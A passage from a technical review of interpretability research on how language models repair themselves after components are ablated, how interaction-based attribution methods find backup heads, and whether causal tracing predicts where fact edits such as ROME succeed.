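|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative fall means the margin rose. The three smallest models repaired all of the damage, while the three largest repaired less than half.

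Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, suppression heads reduce the margin by about 1.1 logits, so the margin can recover substantially if they suppress less after an ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they reduce it by only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues also calculated the margin after each layer. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, but in the two largest it peaked at the end. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and use suppression to correct this, in which case some self-repair would be a by-product of that correction. Suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

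The largest models still have useful backups. Holding the backups fixed increased the fall in the 12-billion-parameter model from 0.58 to 0.88. But the response is spread across more heads in larger models. It took 34 heads to account for 90 percent of the helpful attention response in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Some of the responses may cancel one another.

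These results come from one task with simple sentence templates, although a second model family showed a similar trend. Size can't be the only factor, because the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied restored about 70 percent of the loss in its middle layers, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about a third. Those experiments used different tasks, and one ablated whole layers while the other ablated heads.

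### Experimental faults that hide a component's importance

An ablation can also seem to have little effect because of how the researcher measures it. Accuracy is a poor measure when the model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. GPT-2 small got nearly everything wrong on Huang's addition task and scored 99.5 percent on the copying task. On the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, and ablating one of the five most important heads lowered that to about 0.29 on average. A word with a probability of 0.29 can still be the model's top prediction, so accuracy might not change even though the right word has become much less likely.

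Faulty code can give an important head a low score without raising an error. Huang found code for GPT-2 small that zeroed a slice after the layer had mixed its heads' outputs. The same mistake was just as damaging in DistilGPT2, where the scores had a correlation of only 0.001 with the correct ones. Huang guards against it with a test that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's slice before the mixing and leaves the others unchanged.

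A researcher also needs controls to judge whether an effect is large. Huang compared the five important heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and none of those sets had as large an average effect. Comparing them with sets from the same layers gave a similar result. Huang chose the five important heads using half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half, so that lucky choices would not inflate it.

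In self-repair, unlike with these faults, the ablated component has a substantial direct effect, and removing it changes the contributions of later components or the final rescaling. Without such evidence, a researcher has little reason to attribute a small ablation effect to self-repair.

### What self-repair means for fine-tuning

The efficacy of training a component depends on whether a counterweight or a backup is hiding its effect. Suppose head 4 of layer 9 in the furniture shop's assistant adds $a = 1$ to the score for an apology, and a later neuron acts as a counterweight by always subtracting $0.7a$, which leaves a net contribution of $0.3a$. Ablating the head lowers the score by 0.3, and training the head until $a = 2$ raises it by 0.3. The small ablation effect is therefore a correct sign that training this head alone will achieve little unless its output changes a lot.

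Now suppose that a backup makes up any shortfall in the head's output below 1, so the score is $\max(a, 1)$. Ablating the head changes nothing, but training it until $a = 2$ raises the score by 1. An engineer who relied on the ablation would reject the head even though training it works. The results from Ahmad and colleagues favour the counterweight picture when a signal gets weaker. They don't show what happens when training strengthens a signal beyond its normal level, because that would require doses above +1.

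Other parts of a model can also compensate when a component's weights change but it keeps running, as happens in fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to 4 bits, using deliberately crude settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. If the shop trained one head to weaken a behaviour, backups could undo much of the change in the same way. The training loss would reflect this because it depends on the final output, so gradient descent would keep adjusting the head. But the head might then have to produce a strong opposing signal, with more risk of side effects.

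Self-repair can make ablation understate the side effects of fine-tuning. A model may still answer questions about load ratings correctly after a head is removed, because backups supply the missing information. But a retrained head might add wrong information, which the backups would have to outweigh. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues studied kept responding as the core's signal reversed, but most levelled off when the opposing signal became stronger than normal. Backups that can make up for a missing signal may therefore fail to overcome a strong misleading one. Testing a small model and then fine-tuning a large one is also risky, because the large model may repair much less of the damage.

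Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of response in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning. In Gemma-2-9B, 11 components opposed the verdict in both versions, and all 11 switched to supporting it in both when the researchers pushed the core's signal far enough in the opposite direction. Such couplings can evidently survive extensive further training, so after the shop retrains one head, the rest of the network may still be able to produce the old behaviour.

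If the shop trains only head 4 of layer 9, zeroing that head beforehand shows exactly how the assistant would behave if later training disabled the head and changed nothing else. If the assistant is curt with the head zeroed, its new politeness will depend on that head. Zeroing the head can't show how likely the spring update is to disable it.

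## What do methods that measure interactions add to single ablations?

Methods that measure interactions can identify components that matter only in combination, and they often predict the effect of removing several components better than single ablations do. But researchers have judged these methods almost entirely by how well they predict the effects of further ablations, so there is little evidence that they help predict what fine-tuning will disturb.

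### A primary, a backup and an irrelevant head

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant corrects customers who state a wrong load rating as long as at least one of two heads supplies the true figure. Head p, the primary, normally supplies it, and head b is the backup. A third head, n, plays no part. Ablating any one of the three doesn't stop the corrections, so an engineer who tests them one at a time might decide that all three are safe to retrain. If retraining stops both p and b from supplying the figure, the assistant no longer corrects customers.

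Let $D(M)$ be the damage from removing a set of heads $M$, equal to 0 if the corrections continue and 1 if they stop. Removing any one head gives 0. Removing both p and b gives 1, whether or not n is also removed, and removing n with only one of them gives 0.

The Möbius interaction of a group of components is the part of their joint damage that no smaller group within it accounts for. For a pair, it is the joint damage minus the two single effects:

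$$I_{pb} = D(p,b) - D(p) - D(b) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1.$$

The pairs that include n have an interaction of 0. So does the group of all three, because removing all three does no more damage than removing p and b. The interactions of all the groups within a set always add up to the damage from removing that set.

The sign of the interaction depends on what one measures. If the calculation starts with every head removed and measures the effect of restoring heads, restoring either p or b alone brings success and restoring both achieves no more, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The same redundancy can therefore appear as a positive number in one paper and a negative number in another.

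The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total damage among the individual components. It is calculated here by removing the three heads one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averaging the damage that each head's removal causes over those orders. The corrections stop only when both p and b have been removed. The later of the two to be removed is b in three of the orders and p in the other three, so each has a Shapley value of ½, and n has 0. These values correctly show that p and b both matter, but they don't show that either can replace the other, because they would be the same if p and b each contributed half of the assistant's performance independently.

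A conditional score measures the effect of removing a head when a different head has already been removed. With p already removed, removing b adds damage of 1 and removing n adds none.

| Score | p | b | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Effect after removing p | – | 1 | 0 |

Three heads have eight subsets, so an engineer could test them all. But $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets, which for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small is about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing only pairs would take 10,296 joint ablations, but would miss larger groups. If the assistant had a second backup, c, it would still work after losing any two of p, b and c, so all single and pairwise tests would give 0. The three cyclin D genes in mice are close to this case. Practical methods therefore test a small fraction of the subsets and rely on an assumption about the rest.

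### Finding the backups of a known component

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, to find the backups of components that a researcher has already identified. Call the identified components the primary set, $S$. The researcher removes each candidate $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$. The candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

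$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_u).$$

Here $z_M$ is the list of logits after removing $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of a change in the logits, defined as the variance of the changes with each word weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. For example, if the model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each, a removal that lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 and leaves that of "John" unchanged has size 1. A removal that lowers both logits by 2 has size 0, because the probabilities stay the same.

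For GPT-2 small with three heads in the primary set, CoAx needs 284 evaluations. Two are shared, and each of the other 141 heads needs two more. In the example with p, b and n, the score is 1 for b and 0 for n.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to separate b from n, for any score that uses only a component's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. For example, suppose a model outputs $\max(p, b)$, with $p = 1$ and $b = n = ½$. Heads b and n have the same activation, and slightly changing or removing either one doesn't affect the output, so any such score is the same for both. But if p is removed, the output falls to ½, and then removing b lowers it to 0 while removing n has no effect.

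They also prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits when $S$ is removed equals the sum of all its Möbius interactions with members of $S$. This sum includes pairs, triples and larger groups, which the researcher does not have to calculate separately. But it leaves out interactions with components that are still present. For example, if p has two perfect backups, b and c, removing only p would leave each backup able to compensate for the loss of the other, so CoAx would score both at 0.

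The main test was to find the IOI circuit's eight backup heads, using its three name movers as the primary set. Gong and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CoAx reached 0.941, against 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best of the standard attribution scores. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave 0.758.

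The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, rather than to the loss of just any three important heads. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

A measure of which heads are active together, without removing any, did nearly as well as CoAx at 0.93. This suggests that a researcher can find some backups without conditional ablation. It is consistent with the proof, which covers only information about one component at a time. CoAx had a clearer advantage when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each method's top eight heads and compared the IOI margin with the one from removing the documented backups. The difference was 0.99 for CoAx,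 1.79 for co-activation and 1.24 for random heads.

The documented backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 to the margin. Their contribution rose to 1.68 after the researchers removed the name movers, and their response grew as more were removed. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that a deletion can make a gradual response look like a switch. A high CoAx score shows that a head's effect has grown, but not that the head was inactive before.

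The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with how much repair each head carried out. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they used CoAx to choose heads to add to an incomplete circuit of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. These heads worked better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

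Single tests also miss components that are not backups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scored synergy and redundancy separately for all 45 pairs among ten heads in the IOI circuit. Two heads are synergistic if they achieve more together than separately, and redundant if one can substitute for the other. A pair might be both, depending on which other heads are present, and a single interaction score could then be close to zero. The most redundant pairs combined two kinds of head that both detect the repeated name. Three heads, including head 9.9, a name mover, had almost no effect in single tests but clear effects in pairs.

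### Estimating interactions from random removals

Unlike CoAx, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a primary set to start from, because it estimates interactions from thousands of random removals. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues developed it mainly to find the words in a prompt that affect a model's answer, but they also applied it to attention heads.

1. Remove a random subset of the heads, usually about half of them, and record the model's performance. Repeat this with many different subsets.
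2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the performance from the list of heads that remain.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of Fourier terms, and keep the largest.

A decision tree for the load-rating example would first check whether p is present and, if so, predict success. If p is absent, the tree would check for b, and predict success if b is present and failure otherwise. In practice, ProxySPEX uses boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

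To write this tree in Fourier form, let $x_p$ be −1 if p is present and +1 if it is missing, and define $x_b$ in the same way. Then

$$\text{success} = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}x_p - \tfrac{1}{4}x_b - \tfrac{1}{4}x_p x_b .$$

With both heads present this gives ¾ + ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 1, and with both missing it gives 0. The last term is the interaction, and n does not appear. Simple formulas convert these coefficients into other scores. Multiplying p's coefficient by −2 gives its Shapley value of ½, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives its Möbius interaction of −1. The interaction is negative because ProxySPEX measures performance rather than damage.

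The boosted trees learn efficiently when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that the members of an important group also matter in smaller groups or alone. The example is hierarchical because p and b have individual terms as well as a joint term. If the task succeeded only when exactly one of them was present, only the joint term and the constant would remain. Butler and colleagues found a strong hierarchy among the words and image patches that affected two models' outputs. In simulations without such a hierarchy, the trees performed poorly.

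To test the method on heads, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions on American history. They worked on three layers (96 heads) at a time and measured accuracy on 120 questions under 5,000 random removals, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. They then used the Fourier terms to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

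Using ProxySPEX to choose which heads to prune produced a more accurate model than using a regression that gives each head a single score and ignores interactions, or taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. This was true in the first, middle and last three layers, at every level of pruning tested. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

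The load-rating example shows how interaction terms can help with pruning. Suppose a fourth head, m, adds 0.4 to performance regardless of the others, and there is room to keep only two heads. Across random removals of half the heads, p and b each appear to be worth 0.5, so a method without interaction terms keeps both, for a total performance of 1. A method whose interaction terms show that p and b are redundant keeps p and m instead, for a total of 1.4.

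These estimates describe a model missing about half of the heads in three layers, with the outputs of the remaining heads scaled up to compensate. Fine-tuning usually starts from an intact model, where different interactions may matter.

### Learning what a model can do without

Another approach uses gradient descent to learn which components a model needs, while keeping the model's weights fixed. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a score and chooses a random number $k$ at every training step. It keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components and replaces the others with their values on a different input. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to give its original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the final scores rank the components in an order that should work for circuits of any size.

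The method scores 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well attribution methods find circuits. The runner-up scores 1.95, and random rankings score about 0.25. The benchmark averages performance over circuits of many sizes, and a circuit can score above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The benchmark gives most weight to large circuits, so Arora and colleagues also measured how often small ones gave the right answer. On this measure, their method was ahead of an older gradient-based method or slightly behind it, depending on the type of component.

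A ranking learned from joint removals can still miss a backup. In the load-rating example, the order p, n, b is as good as p, b, n, because keeping p is enough for success however many components are kept. Training might still rank b above n if b helps when p is only partly present, but the final ranking would not show that b is p's backup.

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each respond to one direction in the input and write to one direction in the output. A second network estimates how important each piece is for a given token. Training then imposes a stricter requirement, that the model's output stay nearly the same when any subset of the unimportant pieces is removed or weakened.

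The stricter rule prevents a mistake that testing only one large removal would allow. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might look unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the logit by 1, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

The rule also prevents p and b from both counting as unimportant, because removing the two together stops the corrections. But once p counts as important, the model can work without b, and the training penalises unnecessary importance, so b could get an importance of 0, just like n. The method's guarantee that unimportant pieces can be removed safely holds only while the important ones stay in place, and fine-tuning may change those.

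No one can test every subset, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) weakened the unimportant pieces by random amounts. This recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging combinations and applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces in total, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token.

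The decomposition did not fully meet its own requirement, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are very harmful to remove together. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence was 0.83. It was 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, because a long enough search can exploit faint interference that hardly matters in normal use, but they expect a better method could resist the search for longer.

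They also used the pieces to change the model and measured the side effects. They picked a piece that was active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)" and edited it by hand so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to make the same change while leaving other predictions alone. An adapter trained on only 10 examples did better than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both.

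Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a preliminary test on a task they chose because it looked easy to isolate. The test compares a manual edit with fine-tuning, and it suggests that knowing the right piece helps when training examples are scarce. It doesn't test whether the importance estimates can predict the side effects of fine-tuning.

### Finding task heads without interaction terms

Interaction terms may be unnecessary when a few heads account for most of a model's performance on a task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove random sets of heads, measure the model's accuracy each time, and fit a regression that assumes the heads' effects add up and treats any interaction as noise. The regression also pushes most heads' scores to zero, which lets it find a few important heads from far fewer measurements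 than there are heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 such measurements were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by an average of 40.6 percentage points on maths word problems but only 1.0 point on four general benchmarks. Some of this specificity arises because the researchers excluded a few "universal" heads that many tasks need. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on maths and 37.9 points on the general benchmarks.

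Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX on the same model. With 300 measurements, their method found five heads whose removal lowered maths accuracy by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX used 500 measurements and found five whose removal lowered it by 41.9 points. Bair and colleagues searched all 1,024 heads with their own method but limited ProxySPEX to 96 heads in three layers. This made the search easier for ProxySPEX, because those layers included the two heads responsible for most of the drop in accuracy. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the measurements that Butler and colleagues used.

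This is good evidence that finding the main heads for a task doesn't require interaction terms. It is weaker evidence that interactions don't matter, because the method still removes many heads together. Suppose each run removes each head with probability 0.1. Removing p causes a failure only when b is also removed, which happens in 10 percent of runs, so removing p raises the failure rate by 0.1 on average. The regression would give p and b an effect of 0.1 each and n an effect of 0, while single ablations would give 0 for all three. The regression can therefore detect that p and b matter, but not that they back each other up, and an effect this small could be hard to distinguish from noise.

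Bair and colleagues also compared their method with two slower searches. One ablates each head once and takes the five with the largest effects. The other is a greedy search, a form of conditional ablation that removes the most important head, tests the rest again without it, and repeats this until it has five. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on four tasks without each selection of five heads.

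| Method | Measurements | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single ablations | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy search did the most damage on every task, and its advantage over single ablations was largest for swearing and rhyming. Compressed sensing almost matched the greedy search on swearing with a small fraction of the measurements, but did worse than single ablations on rhyming.

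The exact list of heads is also uncertain. With 100 measurements, compressed sensing found on average only a third of the five heads that single ablations ranked highest for maths. With 300, it found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads cause most of the loss, so the other three hardly affect the result. This doesn't matter if the aim is to show that a task depends on a few heads, but an engineer who retrains all five would be changing some with little reason to.

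### Do interaction scores predict the effects of fine-tuning?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from further ablations. CoAx predicts which heads will matter after a removal, and ProxySPEX predicts the accuracy of a pruned model. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses a single run of the model to estimate how strongly each component influences later ones. It also tests these estimates with ablations, blocking the influences one component at a time and measuring the damage. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between estimates and damage within a layer was 0.72 to 0.96. This is strong evidence that the estimates predict the effects of ablations, but the test involved no training. A method could predict every ablation correctly and still fail to predict what fine-tuning will do, as the earlier example with $r =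 \max(2, a)$ showed.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether interaction scores predict the side effects of fine-tuning. The closest work is about which components to train, and includes experiments on circuits that represent redundancy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) compared training the most synergistic parts of a model, the most redundant parts and a random selection, using five reinforcement learning runs for each. It defined synergy as information that two components carry together but neither carries alone, and measured it from the model's normal activity.

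According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance more when it trained the synergistic parts than when it trained the redundant ones. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, choosing the synergistic parts gave no advantage. The furniture shop's training on two thousand conversations is supervised, so this result is no reason for the shop to prefer synergistic heads. The comparison also measured gains on the target behaviour, and training a component that is good for learning a task could still cause many side effects.

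Methods for choosing what to train often omit interactions. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) selects layers to train by how much each one changes the model's internal representations. This greatly reduced the number of trained parameters with little loss of performance, but the paper leaves open how to find a measure that also captures interactions between layers.

Research on side effects has mostly used other methods. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) detects them with up to 95 percent accuracy by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. This requires fine-tuning the model first, whereas an ablation is supposed to predict side effects beforehand.

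*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studies steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In three models, steering one behaviour significantly changed between 33 and 50 percent of the others tested. Many of these side effects followed a few shared patterns, so it may be possible to forecast them. But the patterns link one behaviour to another and don't identify which components an engineer should avoid training.

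*CoCurve* ran pruning experiments on sets of units matched for single-ablation score but not for interactions. For a direct test, someone could train similar sets until each produced the same improvement in the target behaviour, then compare the damage to everything else.

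## Is the layer where a fact is traced the best layer to edit?

Researchers can trace a fact to particular layers of a language model, but those layers are usually not the best ones to edit and are a poor guide to where an edit will work. Finding one good layer by trial and editing it for every fact tends to work better. Most of the evidence comes from causal tracing, which restores part of a network's activity instead of removing it, so it applies to knockouts mainly by analogy. One experiment used ablation and had the same result.

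### How causal tracing works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream vector at every token and layer.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name and run the model again. It can no longer tell which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
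3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved vector at one token and one layer. Let the later layers recompute, and record how far the probability recovers.

The tracing effect is the increase in probability from restoring one vector. If noise lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.05 and restoring the vector raises it to 0.45, the effect is 0.40.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

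Tracing is a form of patching, so a large effect shows that restoring a component can bring the answer back, but not that the model needs that component. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the noisy one, and the model answers correctly when the total is above 0. The clean total is 2 and the noisy total is −1. Restoring either component raises the noisy total to 0.5, which makes the answer correct. But removing either one from the clean run leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays correct. Both components would therefore look important under tracing but not under ablation. Khemais uses these same contributions to prove that each single-component patch can change a decision when no single-component ablation does, even in a network with no self-repair.

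### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could change a fact in the model by editing the weights of one MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location, ROME takes three steps.

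1. It averages the activations over several texts that end in "Space Needle", which gives the key $k_*$.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

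The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, so subjects whose keys overlap little with $k_*$ are barely affected.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100 percent of the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. They also tested prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other Seattle landmarks when the edit changes the location of one. The old answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of these prompts after editing, compared with 78.1 percent before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed every edited fact, but the old answer was then more probable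 in only 40.4 percent of the neighbouring prompts.

ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases best at around layer 18, close to the tracing peak, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts, which can't show whether a fact that traces strongly to layer 18 is easier to edit there than one that doesn't.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

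In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing results with editing results in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. They edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and measured the tracing effect of the five MLP layers centred on each of those layers.

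Their main measure was the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

A paraphrase score applied the same formula to reworded prompts, and a neighbourhood score measured how little the edit changed answers about similar subjects.

Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default. Edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99 percent. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

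Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so tracing added almost nothing to the choice of layer.

The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks, because much of the variance probably comes from ROME doing badly at the last layer. Its average score was above 96 percent at every other layer tested, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little where the choice of layer explained less. Adding it raised the explained variance from 27.9 to 30.3 percent for ROME's paraphrase score, and from 75.6 to 75.8 percent for the rewrite score when fine-tuning a single layer with a cap on how far each weight could move.

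The ablation experiment used the same facts and edits. Hase and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measured how much the right answer's probability fell. The correlation between this drop and ROME's success was near zero across the layers. So knockouts were no better than tracing at showing where to edit a fact, at least for this model and editing method.

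### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Tracing restores a true answer while ROME inserts a false one, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. They tried each task with four methods: ROME, fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning five layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers. The table shows the most that tracing added to the explained variance in the rewrite score under any method.

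| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy run produced | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 |

The relation was strongest for fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same goal as tracing. Even there, it was statistically reliable but small, and choosing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results. Fact forcing has little practical use. Tracing was almost useless for fact erasure, which is much closer to what engineers want from unlearning.

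### Overriding a fact without removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing concern different questions. Tracing finds where information about the answer appears as the model runs, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change would best alter the answer, which could be in a different layer.

Because layers add to a shared stream, an edit can override a stored fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and an editor makes layer 6 add 5 to the logit of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 16 still adds 3 to "Seattle". Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, tracing shows which of these layers stored the fact during training, but an edit could use another.

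*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. The researchers used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL, then converted the residual stream into word scores after each layer. "South" became the top prediction at layer 42 in the original model, while "Germany" became the top prediction at layer 24 in the edited one. This suggests that the new answer did not come from the model's usual recall process.

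*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. It finds that ROME and MEMIT edits work by exploiting attention and leave the original knowledge in place. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could recover the original answers for other edited facts. If the furniture shop used such an edit to correct a shelf's load rating, the old rating could still be in the model, and later training might bring it back.

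Tracing may also be too unstable to guide editing a single fact. When Benz and colleagues reworded a prompt about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, the layer with the strongest effect varied between 12, 16 and 20. Anyone using tracing to decide where to edit would have chosen a different layer for each wording, though the team tried only a few examples.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

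An edit supports a claim about where a behaviour is located only if the same kind of edit would probably have failed elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

They began with an existing method. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell truthful answers from false ones using the head's output, and they kept the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. While the model ran, they added to each selected head's output a vector pointing from its average on false answers towards its average on truthful ones. They scored replies for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that evasive replies would not score well. The selected heads did much better than random sets of 16 ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

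That is weaker evidence that these heads control truthfulness than it looks, because the vectors came from the same activations as the classifiers, so a head with a poor classifier probably also received a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location by training small LoRA updates, restricted to the heads under test, to favour truthful answers over false ones. Training only the selected heads worked about as well as training without that restriction, but so did training many of the same random sets that had failed before.

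Wang and Veitch then trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched unrestricted training, and none of those five had an accurate classifier. If that rate held throughout the model, more than 200 heads would match unrestricted training, and a researcher who tried only one of them could easily believe it was where the model represents truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch's main score covers only truthfulness and informativeness, so training a random head could still damage other behaviours more than training a selected one. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of what it writes. Wang and Veitch located these heads with classifiers, not ablation, so their experiment tests what a successful edit proves, but not how well a knockout would have chosen the heads.

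### Side effects that success scores miss

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, got their largest reduction in toxic text by editing random layers. They collected about 1,300 prompts that seemed harmless but often led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. To trace the toxicity, they added noise to the most toxic phrase in each prompt and found the largest effects in the first six layers. They then used MEMIT to make the model give a stock refusal.

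| Layers edited | Toxic replies | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |

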